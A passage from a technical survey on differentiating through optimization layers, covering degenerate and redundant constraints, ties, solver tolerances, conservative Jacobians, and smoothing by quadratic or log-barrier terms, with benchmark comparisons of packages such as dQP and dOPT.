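Suppose that the filter's code lists z ≤ 1 twice and the proposal is 2. The solution is still 1. The force balance z − u + λ₁ + λ₂ = 0 now fixes only the sum of the multipliers, λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are all valid. The linear system for the derivatives is

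dz + dλ₁ + dλ₂ = du

dz = 0

dz = 0

Because the constraint appears twice, the matrix has two identical rows and is singular. The system still determines dz = 0, and only how the change du is divided between the two multipliers is left undetermined. The filter still computes min(u, 1), and deleting one copy of the constraint makes the matrix invertible again.

LICQ is thus stronger than the solution itself requires. Pacaud's tutorial describes which properties still hold under weaker conditions. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification requires linearly independent equality gradients and a direction that preserves the equalities while moving strictly inside every active inequality. The doubled limit satisfies it because any step down from 1 moves inside both copies. The valid multipliers then form a bounded set instead of a single point. Kojima proved that this qualification, together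 with the stronger curvature condition for every valid multiplier, makes the solution locally unique and continuous, and that no weaker conditions guarantee this.

The solution also has directional derivatives if every subset of the gradients of the active constraints keeps the same rank near the solution. Linear constraints with fixed coefficients always meet this constant-rank condition. When the condition holds, the solution is piecewise differentiable, although the multipliers may not have even directional derivatives.

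Ralph and Dempe showed how to compute the directional derivative in this situation. A linear program selects the valid multipliers that suit the chosen direction, and the auxiliary quadratic program then uses them. Suppose the two copies have separate limits b₁ and b₂, both currently equal to 1. With the proposal at 2, the solution is min(b₁, b₂). The linear program minimizes λ₁db₁ + λ₂db₂ over the multipliers that sum to 1, so it puts all the weight on whichever limit ends up lower. The quadratic program keeps that limit as an equation and returns dz = min(db₁, db₂). Raising b₁ alone has no effect, but lowering it alone reduces the solution. A duplicate is therefore harmless while both copies move together, but if a network predicts the limits separately, the solution has a kink wherever they are equal.

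Curved constraints need more care, because their multipliers affect the curvature in the linear system. Suppose we project the point (2, 0) onto the unit disc and also list the constraint z₁ ≤ 1. The line z₁ = 1 touches the disc at the solution (1, 0), and the added constraint excludes nothing that the disc allows. The normals are parallel there, so one of the two rows must be removed. Keeping the disc's row gives the correct derivative of ½ for the second coordinate, but keeping the line's row gives 1. The constant-rank condition fails here because the disc's normal turns as the solution moves, while the line's normal stays fixed.

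Real layers can easily end up with redundant constraints. One of the benchmarks of Magoon and colleagues projects onto the probability simplex, the set of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, and also requires each number to be at most 1. These upper bounds are redundant, but at the corner (1, 0) one of them is active along with the sum constraint and the bound z₂ ≥ 0, which makes three active constraints in two dimensions. Designers sometimes add redundant constraints on purpose. *Learning Point Cloud Geometry as a Statistical Manifold* (2026) uses them to tighten a relaxation, an easier problem solved in place of the original, and removes the linearly dependent rows before differentiating.

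### Two items at the same price

Split one unit between two items with costs c₁ and c₂:

minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0

With costs of 3 and 5, the whole unit goes to the first item, and with 5 and 3 it goes to the second. If both cost 4, every split is optimal, and the layer's output depends on how the solver breaks ties. A simplex solver, which moves from corner to corner, returns (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on details such as its starting corner. An interior-point solver approaches (0.5, 0.5), because it stays away from both limits unless one item costs less.

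These answers are equally good only under the predicted costs. If the true costs are 4 and 6, the split (1, 0) has no regret, (0.5, 0.5) has a regret of 1, and (0, 1) has a regret of 2. Changing the solver can therefore alter the training loss even when the network stays the same.

The backward pass also depends on the answer. At (1, 0) the sum and the limit on x₂ pin down both variables. The matrix of the small system is invertible and the gradient is zero, with no sign of the tie except a zero multiplier. At (0.5, 0.5) neither limit is active, and with ν as the multiplier on the sum the system becomes

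dν = −dc₁

dν = −dc₂

dx₁ + dx₂ = 0

The top two equations contradict each other unless both costs change by the same amount. The doubled constraint gave a singular system with many solutions, all with the same dz, but this system usually has no solution. A least-squares solver would still return dν = −½(dc₁ + dc₂) and, if it chooses the smallest answer, dx = (0, 0). The computed gradient would then be zero at the point where the layer's output jumps.

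The optimal cost in this example is min(c₁, c₂), which has a kink at the tie but, unlike the solution, no jump. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) gives the general rule for quadratic programs. If the solution is unique, the optimal cost has a derivative with respect to the linear costs, and that derivative is the solution. At c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 5, for instance, each extra unit of c₁ raises the optimal cost by x₁ = 1. For the optimal cost to have a derivative with respect to the constraints' right-hand sides, the multipliers must be unique instead. A loss that uses only the predicted optimal cost therefore avoids the jump, but regret still has it because it evaluates the chosen split at the true costs.

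### How the failures appear in software

The derivative can be undefined even when the matrix is invertible, and it can exist when the matrix is singular. At u = 1, software that treats the constraint as active returns a derivative of 0, while software that treats it as inactive returns 1. Software that solves the larger system by least squares and takes the solution with the smallest norm returns ½.

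Rounding errors can produce any value in between. Let the solver return a small slack s = 1 − z and a small positive multiplier λ. The larger system then gives

dz/du = s / (s + λ)

The derivative is about 0.99 if the slack is 10⁻⁶ and the multiplier is 10⁻⁸, and about 0.01 if the values are swapped, even though both numbers would count as zero under common tolerances. An interior-point solver stops while both are still slightly positive. At u = 1 the force balance makes them equal, so the resulting derivative is ½.

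Tolerances can also make derivatives wrong at points that are not degenerate. Suppose the proposal is 2 and a loosely converged solver returns 0.99995 instead of 1. If the backward pass treats a constraint as active only when its slack is below 10⁻⁷, it treats this one as inactive and returns a derivative of 1 instead of 0. Magoon and colleagues deliberately provoked this error in a problem with two parameters by combining a solver tolerance of 10⁻⁴ with an active-set tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The computed active sets were badly wrong even far from where the true active set changes. Adding constraints one at a time, as long as they improved the fit to the KKT equations, recovered the right sets. They didn't need this procedure in their main experiments, where the active-set tolerance was looser than the solver tolerance. This suggests that setting the tolerances that way is a simple precaution,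 although it does not help when a constraint is truly weakly active.

Very large gradients tend to appear close to degeneracy, while the matrix is still invertible. For example, the equations z₁ = b₁ and z₁ + 0.001z₂ = b₂ have almost parallel normals and give z₂ = 1000(b₂ − b₁), so a loss gradient on z₂ becomes a thousand times larger when passed back to the predicted limits b₁ and b₂. Near-ties have a similar effect. In a mesh-drawing experiment with a flat objective, Magoon and colleagues added 10⁻⁴ times the identity matrix to make the solution unique. In the two-item problem, the same addition would make x₁ fall at a rate of 5,000 per unit of c₁ while the costs differ by less than 10⁻⁴, and the derivative would be zero once a single item takes the whole unit.

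If a network predicts the constraint matrix itself, near-dependence can also make the forward pass fail. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) found that nearly singular constraint matrices led to undefined outputs, sometimes during ordinary training. They prevented this by bounding the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. With a suitable bound, test performance was at least as good as without one, perhaps because the gradients were steadier.

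Packages handle singular systems in different ways. Magoon and colleagues' dQP switches to least squares when the ordinary solve fails. On the boundary of a second-order cone, *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* removes the singular direction before solving. The robotics solver in *ODYN* (2026) uses a regularized system when the matrix is nearly singular. *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2026) replaces the constraints with smoothed penalties so that the matrix is always positive definite. According to Pacaud, the optimal-control package CasADi determines the active set exactly and uses a factorization that detects singularities. These methods prevent a crash but can produce different gradients, so the same model can train differently in two packages.

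### Do inputs of measure zero matter?

A common argument for ignoring such inputs is that a random input has probability zero of being one of them. Amos and Kolter's theorem supports this for strictly convex quadratic programs. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) give the strongest version of the argument in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*. They study the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(u, 0), which is a projection onto the nonnegative numbers. Its constraint is weakly active at u = 0, where software has to choose a derivative. If the initial weights and the step size are random, then with probability 1 this choice has no effect on any step of training.

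The theorem assumes exact real numbers. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same batches in 32-bit arithmetic, one with a derivative of 0 at the kink and the other with a derivative of 1. The two copies had identical weights until step 65, when the input to one unit was exactly zero, and then they diverged. The researchers also drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers and looked for any difference between the two choices across the whole MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They found one for 40% of the settings in 32-bit arithmetic, all of them in 16-bit and none in 64-bit. A setting counted if even one batch was affected, but such batches were rare, so a typical gradient was still correct. However, accuracy fell as the chosen derivative moved away from 0. Batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer, reduced this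 effect considerably.

Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, point out that the numbers a computer can store form a set of measure zero, so a theorem about almost all real numbers can hold even if automatic differentiation is wrong at every number a computer can store. For ordinary networks with a separate bias for every unit, they show that automatic differentiation is correct wherever the derivative exists. The share of parameter settings without a derivative is at most the number of kinks in the activation functions divided by the number of storable values, which is about 2³² in 32-bit arithmetic. They warn that the result may not extend to activation functions that mix several inputs. Optimization layers generally do this, so the result does not clearly apply to them.

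The defence also assumes that inputs arrive as if at random, and a model's structure can violate that assumption. Duplicate constraints are present at every input. If a network computes each item's cost from its features, two items with the same features have equal costs whatever the weights. Designers also often initialize a network's last layer to zero. If that layer proposes a throttle setting u and the filter requires z ≥ 0, the first proposal in every state is exactly 0, where the constraint is weakly active. Software that treats the constraint as active then returns a zero derivative for the whole dataset, so training never starts, even if the best setting is positive.

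Training can also move a model toward the boundary between active sets. Suppose the filter is again z ≤ 1 and the value of an action is −½(z − 1.5)². With a step size of 0.1, a proposal that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.96 and then to 1.014, just past the kink, where the gradient vanishes and the proposal stays. Smaller steps would leave it even closer to the kink. In the mesh-drawing experiment of Magoon and colleagues, the loss was the squared size of the multipliers, so training pushed them toward zero. The active set changed abruptly along the way, but the loss still reached its target, so crossing such points does not always prevent training from succeeding.

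The harm a degenerate point does depends on what fails there. At a weakly active constraint in a projection, the solution is continuous and its one-sided derivatives are bounded, so an occasional arbitrary choice of derivative is usually tolerable. A generalized Jacobian can make that choice consistent with the chain rule. To obtain one, however, Bolte, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization*, still need an invertible system, and for cone programs they also assume a unique solution with unique multipliers. In their experiments without invertibility, the gradient paths were highly erratic, even for a smooth quadratic objective.

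The measure-zero argument is true for the two-item problem but of little use. Ties are rare when the costs vary freely, but the derivative is zero everywhere else, as in the linear two-plant problem. The ties that the argument dismisses are therefore the only inputs at which a small change in the prediction can change the decision.

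## The case for exact derivatives

One answer to these failures is to keep the true derivative and handle its exceptional points carefully. Wherever the true gradient exists and is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss of the model that will actually run. The gradient of a smoothed layer does not guarantee this, because it is the gradient of a different function. Computing the true derivative also takes only one more linear solve.

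### Differentiating any solver

The dQP package of Magoon and colleagues needs only the solution z from the solver. It uses z to identify the active constraints, which reduces the KKT conditions to linear equations. These equations have the same matrix as the linear system for the derivatives, so one factorization gives both the gradient and any multipliers the solver did not return.

Magoon and colleagues tested dQP on 129 sparse problems from the Maros–Meszaros collection, a standard stress test for quadratic-program solvers. The times below are averages over the 24 problems that all four packages solved.

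| Package | Problems solved | Total time | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| dQP | 129 | 93 ms | 83 ms |
| QPLayer | 77 | 3,261 ms | 433 ms |
| SCQPTH | 55 | 17,067 ms | 3,019 ms |
| OptNet (qpth) | 38 | 9,758 ms | 559 ms |

A fifth package, cvxpylayers, solved only 17 small problems. Much of dQP's lead comes from the forward pass. For each problem, it used the solver that had done best in a public benchmark, while each of the other packages works with its own solver. This is an advantage in practice, but it is little evidence of the quality of the gradients. A problem counted as solved if the errors in its solution were below 1.0 and the backward pass finished without a fatal error. The paper's accuracy figures also measure the solution, not its derivative.

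dQP's speed advantage grows with problem size. dQP took 49 milliseconds to project a vector with 10,000 entries onto the probability simplex, including about 6 milliseconds for the backward pass, while qpth took 71 seconds. With 100,000 entries, dQP took about half a second, and none of the other packages succeeded.

*A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* replaces the linear system with a second optimization. Its software, FFOLayer, adds a linear term to the objective whose coefficients are the loss gradient v multiplied by a small number δ. It then treats the active constraints as equalities and solves again. For a projection onto a set with flat sides, the solution moves from z to z − δJv, so dividing the movement by −δ gives Jv, the gradient that backpropagation needs. In general, the result has an error proportional to δ. On three tasks, training with FFOLayer followed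 the same loss curves as training with exact layers. Its peak memory stayed almost constant as the problems grew, while cvxpylayers ran out of memory at 1,000 variables.

### Curved constraints and cones

dQP handles only flat constraints. Yang, Magoon and colleagues (2026), in *dOPT*, extend its approach to conic programs, which can require a vector's length to stay below a variable limit (a second-order cone) or a symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalues (a semidefinite program).

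Replacing a curved boundary by its tangent is not enough. For the projection of (2, 0) onto the unit disc, the tangent line gave a derivative of 1 for the second coordinate instead of ½, because it ignores how the boundary's normal turns. dOPT adds the missing curvature: the multiplier on ‖z‖ ≤ 1, which is 1, times the second derivative of ‖z‖, which is diag(0, 1) at the solution (1, 0). The matrix Q changes from the identity to diag(1, 2), and the equations are

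dz₁ = 0 and 2 dz₂ = du₂

This gives the correct factor of ½. Classical sensitivity theory already includes the same correction for smooth constraints like this one. The new part applies to points where the boundary has no smooth description, such as the tip of a cone. The set of pairs (x, t) with ‖x‖ ≤ t has its tip at (0, 0), where the norm has no derivative. Yet every proposal close to (0, −1) projects onto the tip, so the solution does not move and its Jacobian is zero. dOPT needs the curvature only along directions in which the solution can move, and at the tip there are none. It treats matrices with several zero eigenvalues similarly. It still assumes strict complementarity and a cone version of LICQ, so it covers sharp corners in the feasible set but not weakly active constraints.

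On second-order cone programs of size 500, dOPT's backward pass took 0.18 seconds, compared with 83 for cvxpylayers and 47 for FFOLayer, which failed on four of the ten problems. dOPT's lead was smaller on semidefinite programs with 100×100 matrices, where it took 7 seconds, compared with 115 for cvxpylayers and 16 for FFOLayer. These rankings depend on the test. In the FFOLayer experiments, FFOLayer's quadratic-program version was faster than dQP, and in each case a method's own developers chose the problems.

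To check the gradients, Yang, Magoon and colleagues compared dOPT's derivative of the optimal value with a known formula. The relative errors were about 10⁻⁹ for second-order cone programs and 10⁻⁷ for semidefinite programs. This check does not test the curvature correction, because the derivative of the optimal value does not depend on it. In the disc example, the gradient of the objective at the solution is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by the Jacobian gives zero whether the Jacobian's last entry is ½ or 1. The support for the correction is therefore the paper's proof. In a learning task with ten simulated vehicles, the layer's output was again an optimal value, a margin of stability. All methods learned nearly the same margin, but training took 129 seconds with dOPT, 242 with the next fastest method and more than three and a half hours with cvxpylayers.

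### Which answers are acceptable at a kink

At a weakly active constraint there is no exact derivative, and packages return different values in its place. At the kink of the filter z = min(u, 1), dQP returns 0 because it counts every constraint without slack as active. Its least-squares fallback also returns 0, since the small system has an exact solution there. FFOLayer returns 1 because it counts a constraint as active only if its multiplier is also positive.

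Conservative Jacobians provide a way to judge such answers. A conservative Jacobian J_F assigns a set of matrices to every input of a function F. The chain rule must hold along every path γ(t) through the inputs:

d/dt F(γ(t)) = V γ′(t) for every V in J_F(γ(t)) and almost every time t

For the filter, the set contains only 1 below the kink and only 0 above it, and at the kink it can contain every number from 0 to 1. A path that crosses u = 1 at nonzero speed is there only for an instant, and the equation has to hold only at almost every instant. A path that rests at u = 1 has zero speed, so both sides of the equation are zero for any V. Both packages therefore return acceptable answers.

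The main advantage of this definition is that products of conservative Jacobians are also conservative, as backpropagation requires. Clarke's older generalized Jacobian, which collects the limits of nearby derivatives and their averages, does not have this property. The drawback is that a conservative Jacobian may contain values unlike any nearby derivative. For example, max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) equals u, so its derivative is 1. Software that sets the derivative of max(u, 0) to 0 at u = 0 returns 0 for the whole expression at that point. Bolte and colleagues demonstrated an error of this kind with the JAX library. Conservative Jacobians allow the error because it occurs at a single point.

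Their implicit-function theorem extends the calculus to layers that solve equations. Suppose the output y = G(x) satisfies F(x, y) = 0, and split each matrix in the conservative Jacobian of F into a part A for x and a part B for y. If every B is invertible, the matrices −B⁻¹A form a conservative Jacobian of G.

Whether B is invertible depends on how one writes the equations. At the filter's kink, the product λ(z − 1) = 0 gave a row of zeros. The same condition, together with λ ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1, can be written as

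λ = max(0, λ + z − 1)

Let s be the derivative of the maximum, which is 0 if the constraint is inactive, 1 if it has a positive multiplier, and anything from 0 to 1 at the kink. Differentiating gives

dz + dλ = du and (1 − s) dλ = s dz

The determinant of this system is (1 − s) + s = 1 for every s, so the theorem applies, and the solution is dz = (1 − s) du. Bolte and colleagues treat cone programs similarly, replacing the maximum with a projection onto the cone. But if the filter's limit appears twice and u = 2, the matrix is still singular and the theorem does not apply.

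When the theorem applies, it leads to a convergence result for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using randomly chosen samples. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the weights stay bounded, the loss converges for almost all initial weights and step-size scales, and every limit point of the weights is critical in Clarke's sense, meaning the generalized gradient there contains zero.

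### Training without invertibility

Two experiments by Bolte and colleagues show how badly training can go when the invertibility condition fails. In one of them, gradient descent adjusts x and y to minimize

(x − s₁)² + 4(y − s₂)²

where (s₁, s₂) is the solution of a linear program: maximize (a + b)(−3x + y + 2) over 0 ≤ a ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 5. The solution is (0, 0) if −3x + y + 2 is negative and (3, 5) if it is positive. Its derivative is zero on both sides of the dividing line, so gradient descent treats the current solution as a fixed target and moves toward it. But (0, 0) is on the positive side of the line and (3, 5) is on the negative side. Each time the path approaches its target it crosses the line, and the target switches.

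The path settled into an endless loop through points that are not critical. Calculations for very small steps show that the loss falls to about 0.5 on each leg and jumps to about 104 at each crossing. The best points are on the line itself. At x = y = 1, every choice of a and b is optimal, and choosing (1, 1) makes the loss zero. The loop appeared with both cvxpylayers and a JAX implementation, and persisted in 20 runs with randomly perturbed problems.

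In the other experiment the solution map is perfectly smooth. The layer returns the z that minimizes ‖z − F(u)‖⁴, which is simply F(u), and gradient ascent maximizes uᵀF(u), an ordinary quadratic function. The trouble comes from the fourth power. In one dimension with F(u) = u, the optimality condition is 4(z − u)³ = 0, and differentiating it gives

12(z − u)²(dz − du) = 0

At the exact solution this equation becomes 0 = 0, although the correct answer is dz = du. Near the solution the coefficient is so small that numerical errors can dominate. Bolte and colleagues took F from the Lorenz equations, a well-known model of chaos, and differentiated the layer with cvxpylayers. The resulting path looked like the Lorenz attractor instead of the path of ordinary gradient ascent on the same function.

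Neither failure implies that exact derivatives are unreliable in ordinary projection layers. The loop occurs only when the solution jumps, which a projection onto a convex set never does. The chaotic path requires an objective without curvature at its minimum, but a projection's objective always has curvature. For projections onto sets with flat sides, dependent constraints are the remaining obstacle.

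### A Jacobian for repeated constraints

Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, remove that obstacle with the HS-Jacobian, a set of matrices from a 1997 paper by Han and Sun. Each matrix comes from applying the usual formula for the Jacobian of a projection to a list of active constraints. The list must contain every constraint with a positive multiplier, for some valid choice of multipliers, and its rows and those of the equality constraints must together be linearly independent. Each such list gives one matrix.

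Searching for a list takes time, but a formula by Li, Sun and Toh makes the search unnecessary. Let H contain the rows of all active inequalities and all equalities. Then

J = I − Hᵀ(HHᵀ)†H

is a member of the set. The symbol † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a symmetric matrix in the directions that it does not send to zero and gives zero in the others. With independent rows, it is the ordinary inverse.

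Suppose the code for the two motors lists their power budget, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, twice, and the policy proposes (0.9, 0.7). Both rows of H are (1, 1), so every entry of HHᵀ is 2 and it has no inverse. Every entry of its pseudo-inverse is ⅛. Every entry of Hᵀ(HHᵀ)†H is then ½, so J has ½ on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere, the same as with a single copy of the constraint. J depends only on the space spanned by the rows of H, so adding a third copy or multiplying a copy by 10 would not change it.

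Yang, Gu and Yuan prove that the HS-Jacobian is conservative for projections onto any set with flat sides, whether or not LICQ holds. The proof uses the piecewise affine structure of these projections. If y is close enough to x, the projection of y exactly equals the projection of x plus J(y − x) for every matrix J in the HS-Jacobian at y. Under LICQ, the HS-Jacobian contains exactly the limits of ordinary Jacobians at nearby points. Without LICQ, it can contain other matrices too. For example, the boundaries of the constraints z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0 all meet at the origin, and the first two constraints imply the third. At a proposal of (0, 0), the HS-Jacobian includes the matrix that removes only the direction (1, 1), but no nearby proposal has that derivative.

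The convergence result concerns Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. It assumes that the gradients and weights stay bounded, and that the step sizes ηₜ have an infinite sum while ηₜ log t tends to zero. This allows steps proportional to 1/√t but rules out constant steps. Under these assumptions, the loss converges with probability 1, and every limit point of the weights is critical, meaning that zero belongs to the average of the samples' conservative gradients, or to the convex hull of its possible values. This is weaker than criticality in Clarke's sense, because conservative gradients may contain extra values. The theory also takes the constraints as given, so it does not cover networks that predict their own constraint limits.

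The experiments compare the method with approximate projections whose iterations are unrolled. In a portfolio task with 493 stocks, training with the HS-Jacobian took less time than with LinSATNet, an unrolling method, and produced a lower training loss and much smaller constraint violations. The same was true for matching points between images. A third experiment trained an ImageNet classifier that mixes eight parallel paths using 8×8 matrices with nonnegative entries, whose rows and columns must each sum to 1. The usual method, Sinkhorn's algorithm, rescales rows and columns in turn and has to store every iteration for the backward pass. Its peak memory was 72,246 megabytes with 20 iterations and 75,786 with 30, while the HS-Jacobian method needed 64,190 and reached a slightly higher accuracy.

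Dependent constraints arise naturally in this last task. If the mixing matrix is the identity, 56 of its entries are zero, and the row and column sums add 15 independent equations. With 71 active constraints in 64 dimensions, LICQ must fail. However, none of the experiments compares the pseudo-inverse with another exact method such as dQP, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the results. An exact forward projection and the absence of stored iterations could account for most of the gains.

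### A solver that misjudges the active set

All these methods compute the derivative from the active set, and a solver of finite accuracy may get that set wrong. The appendix of *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* gives a simple example:

minimize ½(y − a)² subject to y ≤ ax

where a is a fixed number such as 100. The solution is ax for x below 1 and a for x above 1, so its derivative drops from 100 to 0 at x = 1. Suppose that the combined error of the solver's solution and multiplier can be as large as ε. Slightly below the kink, at x = 1 − ε/(2a), the exact solution is a − ε/2 and the multiplier is ε/2. Slightly above it, at x = 1 + ε/(2a), they are a and 0. In both cases the solver may return a and 0. The two inputs differ by only ε/a, but the correct derivatives differ by 100.

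Therefore, no continuous rule can recover the gradient from x and the solver's output. The rule is wrong by about 50 or more just above the kink if it gives more than 50 at x = 1, and just below the kink if it gives less. A more accurate solver brings the two inputs closer together but does not reduce the error.

The argument is correct but has limited practical reach. A continuous rule cannot match a derivative that jumps, even with a perfect solver. Real packages decide which constraints are active by comparing numbers with a threshold, so their rules can jump too. A threshold can still fail when the slack is smaller than the solver's error, but in this example that happens only if x is within roughly ε/a of 1. How much these mistakes matter depends on how often such inputs occur in training.

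The paper answers its own objection with a method that makes such cases rare. Before each solve, the method shifts every limit by a random amount between −ρ and ρ. The probability that any of m constraints is too close to its limit to classify as active or inactive is then at most proportional to mε/ρ. With 100 constraints, ρ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this ratio is 10⁻⁴. The method needs no assumption about the active set, but the feasible set must be large enough to remain nonempty after the shifts.

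However, the random shifts change the training loss to an average over the shifted problems. In the example with a = 100 and ρ = 1, the derivative of the average solution no longer jumps but falls steadily from 100 at x = 0.99 to 0 at x = 1.01. So at the kink, the defence of exact derivatives relies on a form of smoothing. The shifted limits can also be looser than the true ones, so the solution may violate a true limit by up to ρ. The shifts have no effect far from the kink, so the derivative at x = 1.5 is still zero.

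### Stationary points that the layer creates

The convergence theorems guarantee that training converges to a critical point of the loss, but the zero-gradient theorem shows that a layer can create critical points far from optimal. In the example with the limit a₁ ≤ 1 and the best action at (0, 0.5), the proposal (2, 0.5) is a local minimum of the loss, so second derivatives would not reveal a direction that lowers the loss either.

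Bolte and colleagues' proof of convergence for almost all initial weights does not help either, because "almost all" excludes only sets of measure zero, and flat regions can be large. In the example with a single weight θ, every value above 2 is critical, so training that starts at any of these values satisfies the theorem without making any progress.

The pseudo-inverse formula can also stall training where another valid choice of derivative would not. It includes every active constraint, even one with a multiplier of zero, so it always removes as many directions as the active constraints allow. In the throttle example, where every first proposal is exactly 0, the HS-Jacobian contains both 0 and 1, but the formula returns 0. Adam then leaves the weights unchanged and the convergence theorem holds trivially, whereas a derivative of 1 could have let training begin.

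Experiments by Yang, Gu and Yuan show that a model can learn despite such stalls. A projection onto portfolio weights tends to set many of them to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding directions from the gradient, but training still beat the unrolled method. However, the paper reports average losses, which can fall even when some samples receive no gradient.

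## The case for smoothing the embedded problem

Smoothing changes the embedded problem so that it has one solution, which moves gradually as the inputs change. The solver or the backward pass then differentiates this new problem exactly. This loses some accuracy, but the derivative exists everywhere and, with some methods, is never zero.

### A quadratic term

The simplest change adds curvature to a linear objective. For the two-item problem, which splits one unit between items with costs c₁ and c₂, the new objective is

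c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + (γ/2)(x₁² + x₂²)

Substituting x₂ = 1 − x₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives c₁ − c₂ + γ(2x₁ − 1) = 0, so

x₁ = ½ + (c₂ − c₁)/(2γ), clipped to [0, 1]

A tie now has a single answer, the even split. While the costs differ by less than γ, raising c₁ lowers x₁ at the constant rate 1/(2γ). Once they differ by more than γ, the lower-cost item gets the whole unit and the derivative is zero again. With costs of 3 and 5, γ = 1 gives x₁ = 1 and a derivative of zero, while γ = 4 gives x₁ = 0.75 and a derivative of −1/8.

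The second split costs 3.5 and the best one costs 3, so smoothing can cause regret even with perfect predictions, up to γ/8 in this problem. A small γ keeps the regret small but also narrows the range of costs where the gradient is nonzero. As c₁ rises, x₁ has to fall from 1 to 0, and γ only determines how widely that fall is spread.

In *Interior Point Solving for LP-based prediction+optimisation*, Mandi and Guns (2020) credit Wilder and colleagues with using a quadratic term to train through linear programs. The method also handles integer programs if training allows the variables to take fractional values.

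The right γ depends on the scale of the predictions. If a network multiplies both costs by ten, the linear program gives the same decision, but the regularized program gives the solution it would have given with the original costs and a γ ten times smaller. So a network can weaken the smoothing during training just by predicting larger costs.

### A log barrier

A log barrier replaces each inequality with a term that grows without limit as the solution approaches the boundary. For the filter that returns the closest number below 1, with a proposal of 2, the smoothed problem is

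minimize ½(x − 2)² − μ log(1 − x)

where μ is the barrier parameter. Setting the derivative to zero gives x − 2 + μ/(1 − x) = 0. In terms of the slack s = 1 − x, this is s(1 + s) = μ, which has one positive solution. To find how x responds to the proposal u, differentiate x − u + μ/(1 − x) = 0:

dx/du = 1/(1 + μ/s²)

| μ | Solution x | Distance from the exact solution | Derivative dx/du |
|---|---|---|---|
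| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0097 |
| 0.1 | 0.908 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.276 |

The exact filter returns 1 with a derivative of 0. The barrier makes the derivative positive, but only by moving the solution away from the limit, which also creates a safety margin. For small μ, the solution moves by about μ/λ and the derivative is about μ/λ², where λ = u − 1 is the multiplier in the exact problem, so both grow in proportion to μ.

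The gradient is therefore weakest for proposals far outside the feasible set. At u = 11 and μ = 0.1, the derivative is only about 0.001. Suppose the best action is 0, the loss is half the squared distance from it, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1. With μ = 0.01, gradient descent takes roughly 370 steps to move a proposal from 2 back to the limit, but more than 300,000 from 11. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the proposal's distance from the limit.

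The barrier has the opposite drawback at a weakly active constraint. When u = 1, the slack is √μ, so with μ = 0.01 the solution is 0.1 away from the limit, ten times as far as when u = 2. The barrier also removes the kink, so the derivative changes smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the proposal crosses the limit.

The same calculation works for a projection onto a set with several flat sides. If aᵢ is the normal of side i and sᵢ its slack, the Jacobian is

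J = (I + Σ (μ/sᵢ²) aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The Jacobian of the barrier-smoothed filter has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, none exactly 0, so every nonzero loss gradient produces some change in the proposal. This is the strongest mathematical argument for using a barrier in a safety filter. It does not extend to equality constraints, which have no interior and still completely remove the gradient in the directions they constrain.

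### Stopping an interior-point solver early

Interior-point solvers already use a log barrier. They solve a sequence of smoothed problems with smaller and smaller μ, and Mandi and Guns observed that one can stop this sequence at a chosen cut-off during training. Stopping early also saves iterations and avoids numerical trouble when the curvature added by the barrier becomes very small.

Mandi and Guns prefer the barrier to a quadratic term because the barrier includes the limits x ≥ 0. Their derivation with the quadratic term omits these limits from the system it differentiates. In the two-item problem with costs of 3 and 5, a barrier with μ = 0.1 gives x₁ ≈ 0.95 and a derivative of about −0.023, while a quadratic term with γ = 1 gives no gradient. However, the barrier's gradient also shrinks as the cost difference grows, roughly in proportion to μ divided by the square of that difference.

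IntOpt differentiates the homogeneous self-dual form of the linear program, a larger system that combines the program with its dual and always has a solution. As in *OptNet*, the forward and backward passes use much the same matrix. Rounding errors sometimes meant that a part of the system that should have been positive definite was not, so IntOpt adds a small multiple of the identity to that part.

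One experiment tested how the smoothing term and its size affect decisions. A network predicted electricity prices for the 48 half-hours of a day, and a scheduler then assigned jobs to machines. The table below gives the regret on test data. Its column headings are the weight for the quadratic term and the cut-off for the barrier.

| Method | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic term, KKT conditions | 15,744 | 174,717 | 209,595 |
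| Log barrier, KKT conditions | 14,365 | 14,958 | 21,258 |
| Log barrier, self-dual form | 10,774 | 14,620 | 21,594 |

More smoothing helped in every row. An ordinary network trained to reduce prediction error had a regret of 13,322, and only one of the nine settings improved on it. Numerical problems also contributed to the poor results at the smallest cut-off, so the table does not isolate the effect of vanishing gradients.

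In this task, the best IntOpt setting had slightly lower regret (10,774) than SPO (11,073), a method that trains on a surrogate loss, but the difference was much smaller than the spread between runs. IntOpt also did better on a shortest-path task, while SPO was clearly better at choosing real-estate projects under a budget.

In the shortest-path task, IntOpt's predicted costs were wrong by several orders of magnitude, but its decisions were good. Mandi and Guns explain that multiplying all costs by the same number doesn't change the best path. This is true of the exact solver used for testing, but during training, larger costs also weaken the effect of a fixed-size barrier, so the network may have partly undone its own smoothing.

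### Differentiating at a relaxed point

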